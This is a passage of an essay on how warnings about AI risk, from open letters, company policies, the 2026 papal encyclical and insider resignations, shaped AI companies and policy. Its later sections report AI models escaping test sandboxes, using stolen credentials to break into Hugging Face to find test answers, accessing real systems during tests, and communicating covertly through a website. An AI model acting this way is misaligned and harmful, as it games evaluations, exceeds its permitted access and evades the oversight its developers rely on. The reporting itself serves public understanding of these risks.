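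Altman's email is unusually good evidence by the standards of process tracing, because he wrote it in private, before OpenAI was founded, and gave the danger as part of his reason. OpenAI was not the only case. Tallinn, who helped found the institute behind the pause letter, had invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

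Google would have worked on powerful AI even without the early warnings. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and it had a capable chatbot that it was reluctant to release. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google to hurry, so the early warnings probably helped start the race that later ones tried to stop. In 2015 a frightened billionaire could turn a field with one clear leader into a contest. The effect should be weaker now, because a new company would be joining an existing race. People with the same fears also funded much of the early research on AI safety, and nobody has a good way to weigh that against the time lost to the race.

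### A company that adopted the warning

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever competitors did. Unlike the proposed six-month pause, this commitment depended on a condition rather than a fixed date, and it covered only one company.

Under the policy, Anthropic added stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Those protections cost money and annoyed some users, but they let the company continue development. Anthropic never announced a pause in training under the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while competitors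 moved ahead quickly. The new version commits Anthropic to delay development only if it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's leaders still believed in the danger, or at least still talked about it. Amodei called for slower progress seven months later. Kaplan's argument was about whether one lab stopping by itself would reduce the danger. In the two-lab example, a lab will race, however much it fears the disaster, if it thinks the risk will be the same whatever it does. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 also blamed competition.

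The Center for AI Safety is less charitable, accusing Anthropic of weakening its policy while presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. A pledge to stop training would have been awkward to explain in a share sale. Worry about either rivals or investors would have led to the same decision, and only Anthropic's internal records could show which mattered more. Anthropic dropped the pledge after 29 months and needed nobody's permission to do so.

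## Religious warnings and the 2026 papal encyclical

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching on faith or morals) on AI. Three months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Olah said that every frontier developer works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for critics outside those incentives. Religious bodies come closer to this than most, because few of them make money from AI, and they have several means of influence that the signers of an open letter lack.

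### Pulpits, hospitals and shares

The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members and runs more than 200,000 schools and 5,000 hospitals. Its priests can return to a subject for years, and its schools can teach it to every pupil.

The Church is also a large customer through its hospitals. Catholic hospitals treat about one in seven hospital patients in the United States, and they follow directives from the bishops, including bans on abortion and sterilization. In 2010 the bishop of Phoenix stripped a hospital of its Catholic status after its staff ended a pregnancy to save the mother's life. If the bishops added a directive that no software may refuse treatment without a doctor's review, vendors would have to comply to sell to those hospitals.

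Religious investors can put proposals to a company's other shareholders. A Catholic order, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, filed the 2019 proposal to stop Amazon from selling its Rekognition software to governments. Amazon tried to keep the proposal off the ballot, but the US securities regulator would not allow it. The sisters could therefore bring the question to Amazon's shareholders, but they owned far too little stock to decide the vote, and only about 2.4% of the votes went in favor.

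Some religious bodies have a formal place in government. Twenty-six Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords, and one of them, Steven Croft of Oxford, served on its AI committee in 2017 and 2018. The Holy See, the Catholic Church's central government, has diplomatic relations with more than 180 countries and takes part in some treaty talks as a full member.

### The Rome Call

On February 28, 2020, the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics along with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry. According to Rome Call's *The call*, signers commit to six principles and agree to ask for AI that is not aimed solely at greater profit or at gradually replacing people at work.

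The principles asked little of Microsoft, which had published nearly the same six in 2018.

| Rome Call, 2020 | Microsoft, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Inclusion | Inclusiveness |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Impartiality | Fairness |
| Reliability | Reliability and safety |
| Security and privacy | Privacy and security |

Fortune (2020) noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon had not signed, and expected critics to find the principles vague and hard to enforce. The Next Web raised the suspicion of "ethics washing", in which companies make vague promises to deflect criticism and avoid regulation.

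On Rome Call's *Join Us* page, the organizers ask each organization not only to sign but also to make concrete commitments, report on what it has done and involve other partners. The page lists no audit or penalty, so a company that signs and then does nothing risks only embarrassment.

Facial recognition offers a rough test of whether signing the Rome Call mattered. IBM and Microsoft had signed it and Amazon had not, yet all three limited sales to police in the same week of June 2020. IBM went furthest, but it had little facial recognition revenue to lose. In early 2023, while Microsoft was hurrying OpenAI's models into its products, it laid off the team that helped designers apply its AI principles, which also counts against the Rome Call. It kept other staff who worked on responsible AI.

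Neither episode settles the question. Settling it would require comparing companies that signed with similar ones that didn't, before and after the signing, and nobody appears to have done that.

Perhaps this standard expects results from a charter too soon, since a charter may work by slowly changing what companies regard as normal. In *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025) study the charter as an ethical norm that institutions are coming to adopt. The list of signers has grown. When Salesforce joined, the Vatican named Cisco and Qualcomm among the companies that had signed earlier, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

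### Other faiths

The Rome Call's organizers have had more visible success with other religions. In January 2023 Pope Francis received Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, the Islamic scholar Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, the president of Microsoft and a vice-president of IBM at a Rome Call meeting (Francis (2023), *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*). Justin Welby, then archbishop of Canterbury, signed the call in April 2024. That July, religious leaders met in Hiroshima, chosen because of the atomic bombing. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven religions and sixteen new signers, with Buddhists and Hindus among those present. WCRP Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) includes the Rome Call along with an addendum and an appeal from the meeting.

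The Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (I.M.A.M.), an American Shia Muslim organization, was added to the list of supporters on the Rome Call website in January 2026. In its *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, I.M.A.M. tells its community that efficiency and economic gain are not enough to guide AI.

Many other religious statements mainly tell believers how to think about or use AI. In 2019 about 70 American evangelicals signed a statement of principles that accepted AI in warfare as long as people oversee any lethal action. The same year, a legal committee of Judaism's Conservative movement approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins, who argued that people remain responsible for what their autonomous machines do. In 2024 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints adopted principles for its own use of AI.

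Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 urging government and industry leaders to develop AI with caution. In May 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders close to Donald Trump, wrote to him supporting American leadership in AI but warning against machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. In his AI plan, published two months later, Trump promised to remove rules that slowed companies down. The letter had no visible effect on the plan, although few people who warn about AI have had better access to a president than Moore and Rodriguez.

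### What Leo asked for

Pope Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 15, 2026 and released it on May 25. The day after signing, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026).

Leo wants the world to "disarm" AI, which includes keeping it from making war worse but covers much more than weapons. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) quote his broader fear in their headline, *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death.'* Software that shuts poor people out of credit or medical care would presumably need disarming too, because it excludes them.

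Leo wants "adequate regulatory tools capable of upholding justice" from states, as quoted in *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026). Legislators would still have to decide what counts as adequate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the letter as a plea for guardrails so that AI would reduce inequality and poverty instead of making them worse.

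Leo's demands challenge the core of how companies earn money. According to a summary by Georgetown University, a Jesuit institution, he wants AI to empower workers and not replace them, and data to be a common good and not the exclusive property of a few private firms. He also wants shared democratic control over AI, and wants it to protect children. When an audit found errors in their facial recognition, Microsoft and IBM adjusted their products. A developer that sells software to do office work more cheaply than people can't easily meet Leo's demand about workers that way.

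Leo gives believers a more modest task, which starts with paying attention to the decisions people are making now about how to build and use AI. He addressed the letter to everyone of good will as well as to Catholics.

The signing came 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on the rights of industrial workers. The history of *Rerum Novarum* shows how religious teaching can become law, and how long that may take. In 1906 an American priest, John Ryan, drew on it to argue that employers owe every worker a living wage. Another priest, Edwin O'Hara, campaigned for a minimum wage in Oregon, which in 1913 passed one of the first enforceable minimum-wage laws in the United States. O'Hara then chaired the commission that set the wages, and an employer sued him. The law survived when the Supreme Court split evenly in 1917. Reformers with no interest in the pope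 were also campaigning for minimum wages, so Oregon might well have acted without the encyclical, but Ryan and O'Hara said that it had motivated them.

That law came 22 years after the encyclical. The National Catholic Reporter points out that Leo XIII was writing more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began, while Leo XIV has written near the start of the change he describes. This gives Catholics a chance to influence AI early, but if the AI companies' own forecasts are even roughly right, they have less than 22 years to do so.

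### Anthropic on the stage

According to the National Catholic Reporter, Pope Leo XIV was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and he shared the stage with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, a 33-year-old atheist. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said companies like his own face pressure to stay commercially viable, stay at the front of research, serve geopolitical aims, and satisfy pride and ambition. He said these pressures will always influence the people in the companies, however sincere they are, and asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

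Olah also named three questions on which he wanted the Church's help. The first was how to share the gains from AI globally. Rich countries might keep them while people everywhere lose work, and he knew of no mechanism to prevent that. The second was what a good life looks like when AI is everywhere, which families need to decide. The third was how to interpret the states researchers keep finding inside AI models that work somewhat like joy or fear, which he said he did not know how to do.

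PBS noted the tension in Leo criticizing AI companies while hosting one of them at the event. An obvious objection is that appearing beside the pope makes a company look trustworthy. Anthropic sold shares to the public six months later, and by then its critics had accused it of exploiting its reputation for safety. Although nobody has shown that the Vatican event influenced any investor, it gave the company publicity that would be hard to buy.

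On the other hand, in front of reporters from around the world, Olah admitted something that executives usually avoid saying. His account also fits the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. But he left out the more telling implication that, if commercial pressure will always influence a company, critics who can't affect its revenue or legal position will struggle to offset that pressure. Olah included governments among those he wanted to "push events in a better direction", but he proposed no law and announced no change in what Anthropic would build.

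### Six months of reactions

Polls since the release mostly measure how much people like the pope. In *Pope Leo is very popular, though partisan polarization is growing, survey finds*, Hertzler-McCain (2026) reported that 78% of American Catholics viewed Leo favorably in June and 12% unfavorably. Approval was 84% among Catholics who lean Democratic and 72% among those who lean Republican (Hertzler-McCain, 2026). The Catholic Review reported that an Economist/YouGov poll taken in the week after the launch put Leo 54 points ahead of Trump in net favorability. Popularity gives a messenger an advantage, but none of these figures shows whether anyone thinks differently about AI.

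A survey by ACS Technologies (2026), which sells software to churches, provides a baseline for opinion before the encyclical. It asked 1,500 Americans about AI and other topics in March, two months before the release. The company said its findings closely mirrored Leo's concerns. If so, the encyclical had less room to change opinions. Only 21% of the respondents, or about 315 people, were Catholic, so in a repeat survey with a new sample of the same size, Catholic opinion would have to shift by about 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. No known survey has asked Catholics the same questions about AI before and after the encyclical.

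The encyclical got plenty of attention in Washington. More than a quarter of the members of Congress are Catholic, as is Vice President JD Vance, who commented in the first week along with Senator Amy Klobuchar and other officials (Scanlon, in *Washington Roundup*). On June 17, three theologians explained the text at the Capitol, according to Boston College's *Congressional briefing on 'Magnifica Humanitas'*. The Jesuits' advocacy office sent Congress a guide to the policies Leo had suggested. The office's head, Chris Kellerman, told America Magazine that he wanted to spare legislators from reading the whole encyclical and that he sensed a "real hunger" among them for moral guidance.

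Flores, citing Catholic policy experts, reported that the encyclical was already entering discussions about children's online safety and worker protection. Elham Tabassi, who directs AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, told the National Catholic Reporter that she did not expect the encyclical to lead to any legislation, though it might influence important conversations.

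American bishops were also lobbying on AI before the encyclical. In 2025 several committee chairmen wrote to Congress with principles and policy recommendations (USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*). The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo's Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* reported that their doctrine committee would coordinate the work from then on. Anyone who wants to credit *Magnifica Humanitas* with a future law will have to separate its effect from this earlier lobbying and from everything else that alarmed legislators in 2026. A staff memo that took a clause from the Jesuits' guide would be good evidence of that effect, unlike a speech that quotes the pope in favor of a bill the speaker already supported.

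Some prominent people in technology responded warmly. Bill Gates wrote in August that the encyclical "lays a strong foundation for the work that needs to be done". Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, met Leo and then wrote to the heads of AI companies, asking them to live up to Leo's principles, according to Webull. Khanna can vote on laws that would bind those companies, but in his letter he only passed on the warning.

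No AI company has publicly attributed a canceled product or a changed plan to the encyclical, and no large Catholic hospital network or school system is known to have rewritten its purchasing rules because of it. The Vatican already had a decree, in effect since January 2025, that governs how offices in Vatican City may use AI and prohibits discriminatory uses, but it applies to a state with fewer than a thousand inhabitants. A similar decree for Catholic hospitals would affect many more vendors and would not need any legislature's approval.

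### How the climate encyclical fared

Researchers were better prepared for *Laudato Si'*, the encyclical on the environment that Pope Francis released on June 18, 2015, because they knew it was coming and could survey people beforehand. The Pew Research Center found that 71% of American Catholics believed the Earth was warming. They already disagreed along party lines about the cause, with 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans attributing it to human activity.

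Nan Li and colleagues, working with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, interviewed about 1,400 Americans by phone in the week before the release of Francis's climate encyclical and about the same number roughly two weeks after it. Overall, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more worried about climate change than people who had not. But liberals who knew of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who knew of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard the message also gave Francis less credibility on climate change. Awareness may not have caused all of these differences, since people who follow such news differ from people who don't, but the pattern suggests that some conservatives resolved the conflict between their views and the pope's by trusting him less.

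A longer study was more encouraging. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed Americans in the spring of 2015 and again that fall, after Francis had visited the United States. The share who thought global warming was happening rose by 4 points among all Americans and by 10 points among Catholics. About a fifth of Americans are Catholic, so the rise among everyone else must have been about 2.5 points:

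(4 − 0.2 × 10) ÷ 0.8 = 2.5

The pope's message added about 7.5 points among Catholics, according to a difference-in-differences estimate. That figure is probably too precise, because the survey included few Catholics and people of other religions had also heard Francis. In the fall, 35% of Catholics and 17% of all Americans said his position had influenced their views, though people are poor judges of what influences them.

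These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The first covered only about three weeks, before the pope's visit, when many Americans had not heard of the encyclical. The second allowed time for the message to spread, but other news could also have affected the results in that time.

Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues avoided that problem with an experiment that controlled who saw the messenger. They showed some people a photograph of Francis before asking them about climate change, and those people were more likely than others to call it a moral issue. This fits the idea that a religious leader can change what kind of issue people think they are judging. However, the experiment measured responses within minutes, as most experiments on AI messages do. The Yale and George Mason group also found that exposure to the pope's message was associated with certain kinds of political action among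 people already convinced of the danger.

Any lead Catholics gained did not last. In a 2022 Pew survey, 57% of Catholics called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, the same share as among all Americans. Among Catholics, 82% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said so.

One reason may be that many Catholics never heard the message in church. Sabrina Danielsen and colleagues collected 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their dioceses from June 2014, a year before the encyclical, to June 2019, four years after it. Only 93, or 0.8%, mentioned climate change. The bishops control the Church's main channel to its members, and most did not use it to talk about climate change. They have been far more active on AI, as their letter to Congress shows.

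Church institutions responded more than church members did. Hundreds of Catholic organizations have pledged to sell their investments in fossil fuels, and in 2020 the Vatican encouraged others to avoid companies that harm the environment. A board could make these decisions by itself. Their effect on oil production is doubtful, since somebody else buys the shares.

Leo may have an easier task than Francis because AI divides Americans less by party. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. A socialist senator and evangelicals who support Trump have both warned about it. That could change if one party takes up AI regulation as a cause, and the 12-point gap in Catholics' approval of Leo suggests where the split would appear.

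### Autonomous weapons and blinding lasers

For more than a decade, the Holy See has asked governments to prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, an AI demand narrow enough to write into a treaty. In 2014, more than 70 religious leaders, including Desmond Tutu, supported a ban in an interfaith declaration. Francis repeated the demand to leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in June 2024, telling them that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". The Catholic Review reported that the American bishops' 2025 letter described human control over any weapon system as essential.

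Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members ban or restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. The Holy See is a full member, but members decide by consensus, so any country can block a protocol. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding principles. A group of experts has since worked on a draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and regulate the rest. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations.

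The group held its last planned session in late August and early September 2026, and was due to report to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and the strongest military powers are an obstacle to one. When a UN committee voted in November 2025 on a resolution urging progress, 156 countries supported it and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the opponents, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997, but the countries most able to build the weapons would probably stay out.

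The same convention produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before any army was known to have used them widely in battle. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then gathered doctors and weapons experts to study what such lasers would do to soldiers. By 1995, a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser at arms fairs, and the US Army was about to produce a system that could damage eyes. The United States had resisted a ban, but that September, under pressure from Human Rights Watch and members of Congress, the Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Countries adopted the protocol in October, and the army canceled its system the same month.

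Here a warning led to a law that came in time. The case is well documented, because the Red Cross started its work years before governments agreed and the American reversal came just before the final talks. The ban has no inspectors, though, and its members rely on one another's promises and on their own military law.

Armies gave up little under the 1995 protocol, which covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and a soldier could still kill an enemy with an ordinary rifle at the ranges where blinding him would have been useful. Delegates could describe the forbidden injury in a few words, and doctors could recognize it.

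Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict on each count. A drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, which is why both sides in Ukraine have been developing such drones. The difference between a drone that needs a person's approval and one that does not may be a line of software that an inspector would never see. Governments also disagree about how much a person has to do for it to count as human control.

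A company can refuse to supply the technology to a government, but the government may have more power than the company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which is roughly what the Holy See would want from a supplier. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain and turned to competitors.

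## Warnings from inside the AI companies

Employees of AI companies know things that bishops and university professors can only guess at, such as how a model behaves before its release. They can also put pressure on their employers, who need their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract for software to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired, and he was back in the job within days.

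Nobody has organized a threat on that scale to make a frontier developer slow down. Employees who thought their company was moving too fast have mostly resigned one at a time, or signed a public statement and stayed.

### Similar warnings, unequal audiences

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Google went ahead with training Gemini after he left.

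A year later Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that its board had set up a safety committee with Altman as a member, and that the company had begun training its next frontier model. Leike joined Anthropic.

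In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let staff raise concerns without punishment, but did not ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI had already made a concession in May, when it released former employees from a promise never to criticize the company. It did so after Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their shares if they refused to sign. The change required little of the company, but it made later warnings safer to give.

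Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Gizmodo wrote that the letter left the peril mostly undefined. Sharma attributed it to a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one, and cited a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism".

*Pacing the Frontier* was more specific. On July 28, 2026, its signers urged Washington to back international work on ways of pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison noted that the list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,324 by early August.

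*Pacing the Frontier* had some support from management. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, apparently because they saw some risk in signing.

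Jacob Coxon was much less prominent than Hinton or Leike. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

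Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. By September 10, Coxon's had more than 150 million, according to Fortune (2026). These counts are only a rough measure of attention, because X adds a view each time it shows somebody a post. One person can account for several views, and many people scroll past without reading.

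### Why Coxon's post spread

Coxon was the least senior, so seniority can't explain the difference. His message was easier to understand than Sharma's and more alarming than Leike's complaint about one company's priorities. But Hinton had also talked about catastrophe, and he later won a Nobel Prize.

Timing probably mattered more. Hinton resigned when ChatGPT was five months old and most people were still marveling at it. By September 2026, many Americans were angry about data centers, and OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. Focus groups found catastrophe less far-fetched after hearing about that hack, which suggests why such an audience might take Coxon seriously. Current Anthropic employees also backed him within hours, and nobody had backed Sharma as prominently.

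Lichtenberg offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. When many people repeat a claim, it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, so even more people repeat it. Some may join in because they think the others know something, and some to avoid looking foolish or callous.

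A crowd can become certain on very little evidence. Suppose each person has a private clue about whether a danger is real, each clue is right 70% of the time, and people announce their conclusions one after another. If the first two say the danger is real, the third should agree even if their own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone afterward is in the same position and agrees too. A thousand more people would then add no evidence, and if there is no danger, the chance that the first two are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

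A true warning can spread the same way, so a cascade would not mean that Coxon was wrong. It would mean only that 150 million views are no better evidence for his claim than 1 million views were for Sharma's.

Kuran has also studied how people hide their real opinions until others speak up, which could produce the same sudden burst of agreement. Coxon accused executives of phrasing their fears to sound sensible in the press. If his colleagues had held back for similar reasons, his post prompted them to voice beliefs they already had, and their agreement reflected more than imitation.

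### What insiders can vouch for

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating Anthropic's value (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He still had shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too, and the strict rules he favored were unlikely to raise its value. If he had thought the danger was invented, he would have had a good reason to stay two more months. Giving up the shares is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

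Coxon's post made one claim about AI itself and another about its developers, who he said believe their work could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that it could happen in the next few years, and their colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These researchers know what they and their coworkers believe, so their replies are strong evidence for Coxon's claim about developers, at least for the safety researchers at Anthropic.

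Warnings from employees are weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. The employees have seen unreleased models, but they also share an office and read the same arguments, and many took the job because they were already worried. They could easily all err in the same direction. Hubinger's figure is at least double the 5% that was typical among AI researchers in 2023, though 5% is also alarming.

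Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he feared that it would start to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under. His warning was about the future, so nobody could confirm it by inspecting Anthropic's files.

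The insiders' agreement made some outsiders angry at the company. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, simply thought Coxon was wrong, and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

### Incidents, pauses and what prompted them

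On July 21, seven weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, while taking a hacking test. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

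Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own records and found three incidents in which its models had accessed real organizations' systems during tests. According to a letter from Representative Casar (2026), the earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the environment was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. News of a competitor's accident had prompted Anthropic to look for its own, which years of general warnings had apparently not done.

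Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| What the company stopped | Reported reason | Latest prominent staff warning |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, July:** research models that could run code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Sharma's resignation, five months earlier |
| **OpenAI, August:** some training of models meant for release, for two weeks | Hugging Face incident and a new model's hacking ability | July letter, three weeks before the announcement |
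| **Anthropic, by September 2:** some training | Hacks by rogue AI agents | July letter, five weeks earlier |
| **OpenAI, after September 20:** training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | Coxon's post, 12 days earlier |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the company's August decision to pause reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "critical". It had previously pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. This voluntary commitment may have contributed to the pause, with the incident adding urgency.

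The pause was real but modest. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that computing for the hack investigation had cost $4 million to $15 million. Yet on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released Astra, which was more capable than its earlier models and harder to monitor.

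Anthropic's pause also came before Coxon's post. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported it six days earlier.

The September pause followed a smaller accident. OpenAI had given an agent a search task and a stored copy of the web to use instead of the live internet, but the agent found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, as quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted the other work until it had fixed the gap and retested the system. It had resumed training by October 24, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which gives the same reason for the pause.

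OpenAI did not cite a staff warning in its published explanations for the pauses. It had no obvious reason to hide such an influence in August, since it had endorsed the July letter and used the word "pacing" in its announcement. The incidents are therefore the best explanation for the pauses. They exposed specific faults, and work resumed once engineers had fixed them.

But OpenAI's earlier conduct suggests that public alarm also mattered. In late May, one of its teams noticed models communicating without permission, and nobody escalated the matter. Officials later learned that agents had turned a German website into a message board, but they said nothing about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). When a single agent reached a chatbot in September, OpenAI halted most work on its best models and published a report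 within about a week. The damage at Hugging Face may be enough to explain OpenAI's much greater caution, but by then legislators, reporters and its own employees were also watching for the next accident, which made concealing one riskier.

Employees may also have had influence in private. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, linked the August pause to how OpenAI's researchers would have reacted without one. The fear of losing researchers could influence a company's decisions even if nobody organizes a walkout. OpenAI's internal messages might show whether that happened. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had warned it of the risk before its own incidents, and says he did not get a full answer.

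Earlier that summer, the government had delayed products more directly, without executives having to change their minds about the danger. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials objected to its abilities.

### Congress before and after the post

Some proposals that seemed to respond to Coxon's post predated it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned (Hajdari, 2026, *'A gamble with our lives'*). Representative Ted Lieu's bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems was attracting support in August. On September 4, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a statement published by the New York State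 Assembly (2026).

Congress was doing almost nothing at that point. That same day, Irwin wrote that Sanders, Casar and others had asked for hearings on the Hugging Face hack, and that 20 representatives had signed a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson. No committee appeared to be preparing a hearing. A staff member said the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void".

A week later, dozens of members were calling for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Most were Democrats, but Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Because so little time passed between the two reports, the contrast is fairly good evidence that Coxon and the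 colleagues who supported him caused much of the excitement. However, newspapers also revealed the German breakout that week, which may also have contributed.

Congressional leaders did not change course. Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and showed no interest in a broader AI law. The House had four working days left before the November election. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to support a select committee, and many of his colleagues spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Representative Greg Landsman said that even the industry wanted regulation and that Johnson didn't care.

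Coxon could give legislators a reason to act but could not make room on the legislative calendar. Casar's power was also limited. As a member of the minority party, he could send Anthropic letters but could not issue a subpoena to force it to answer his questions. Anthropic withheld the logs he requested and, by his count, did not fully answer most of his questions.

### The company chiefs call for pacing

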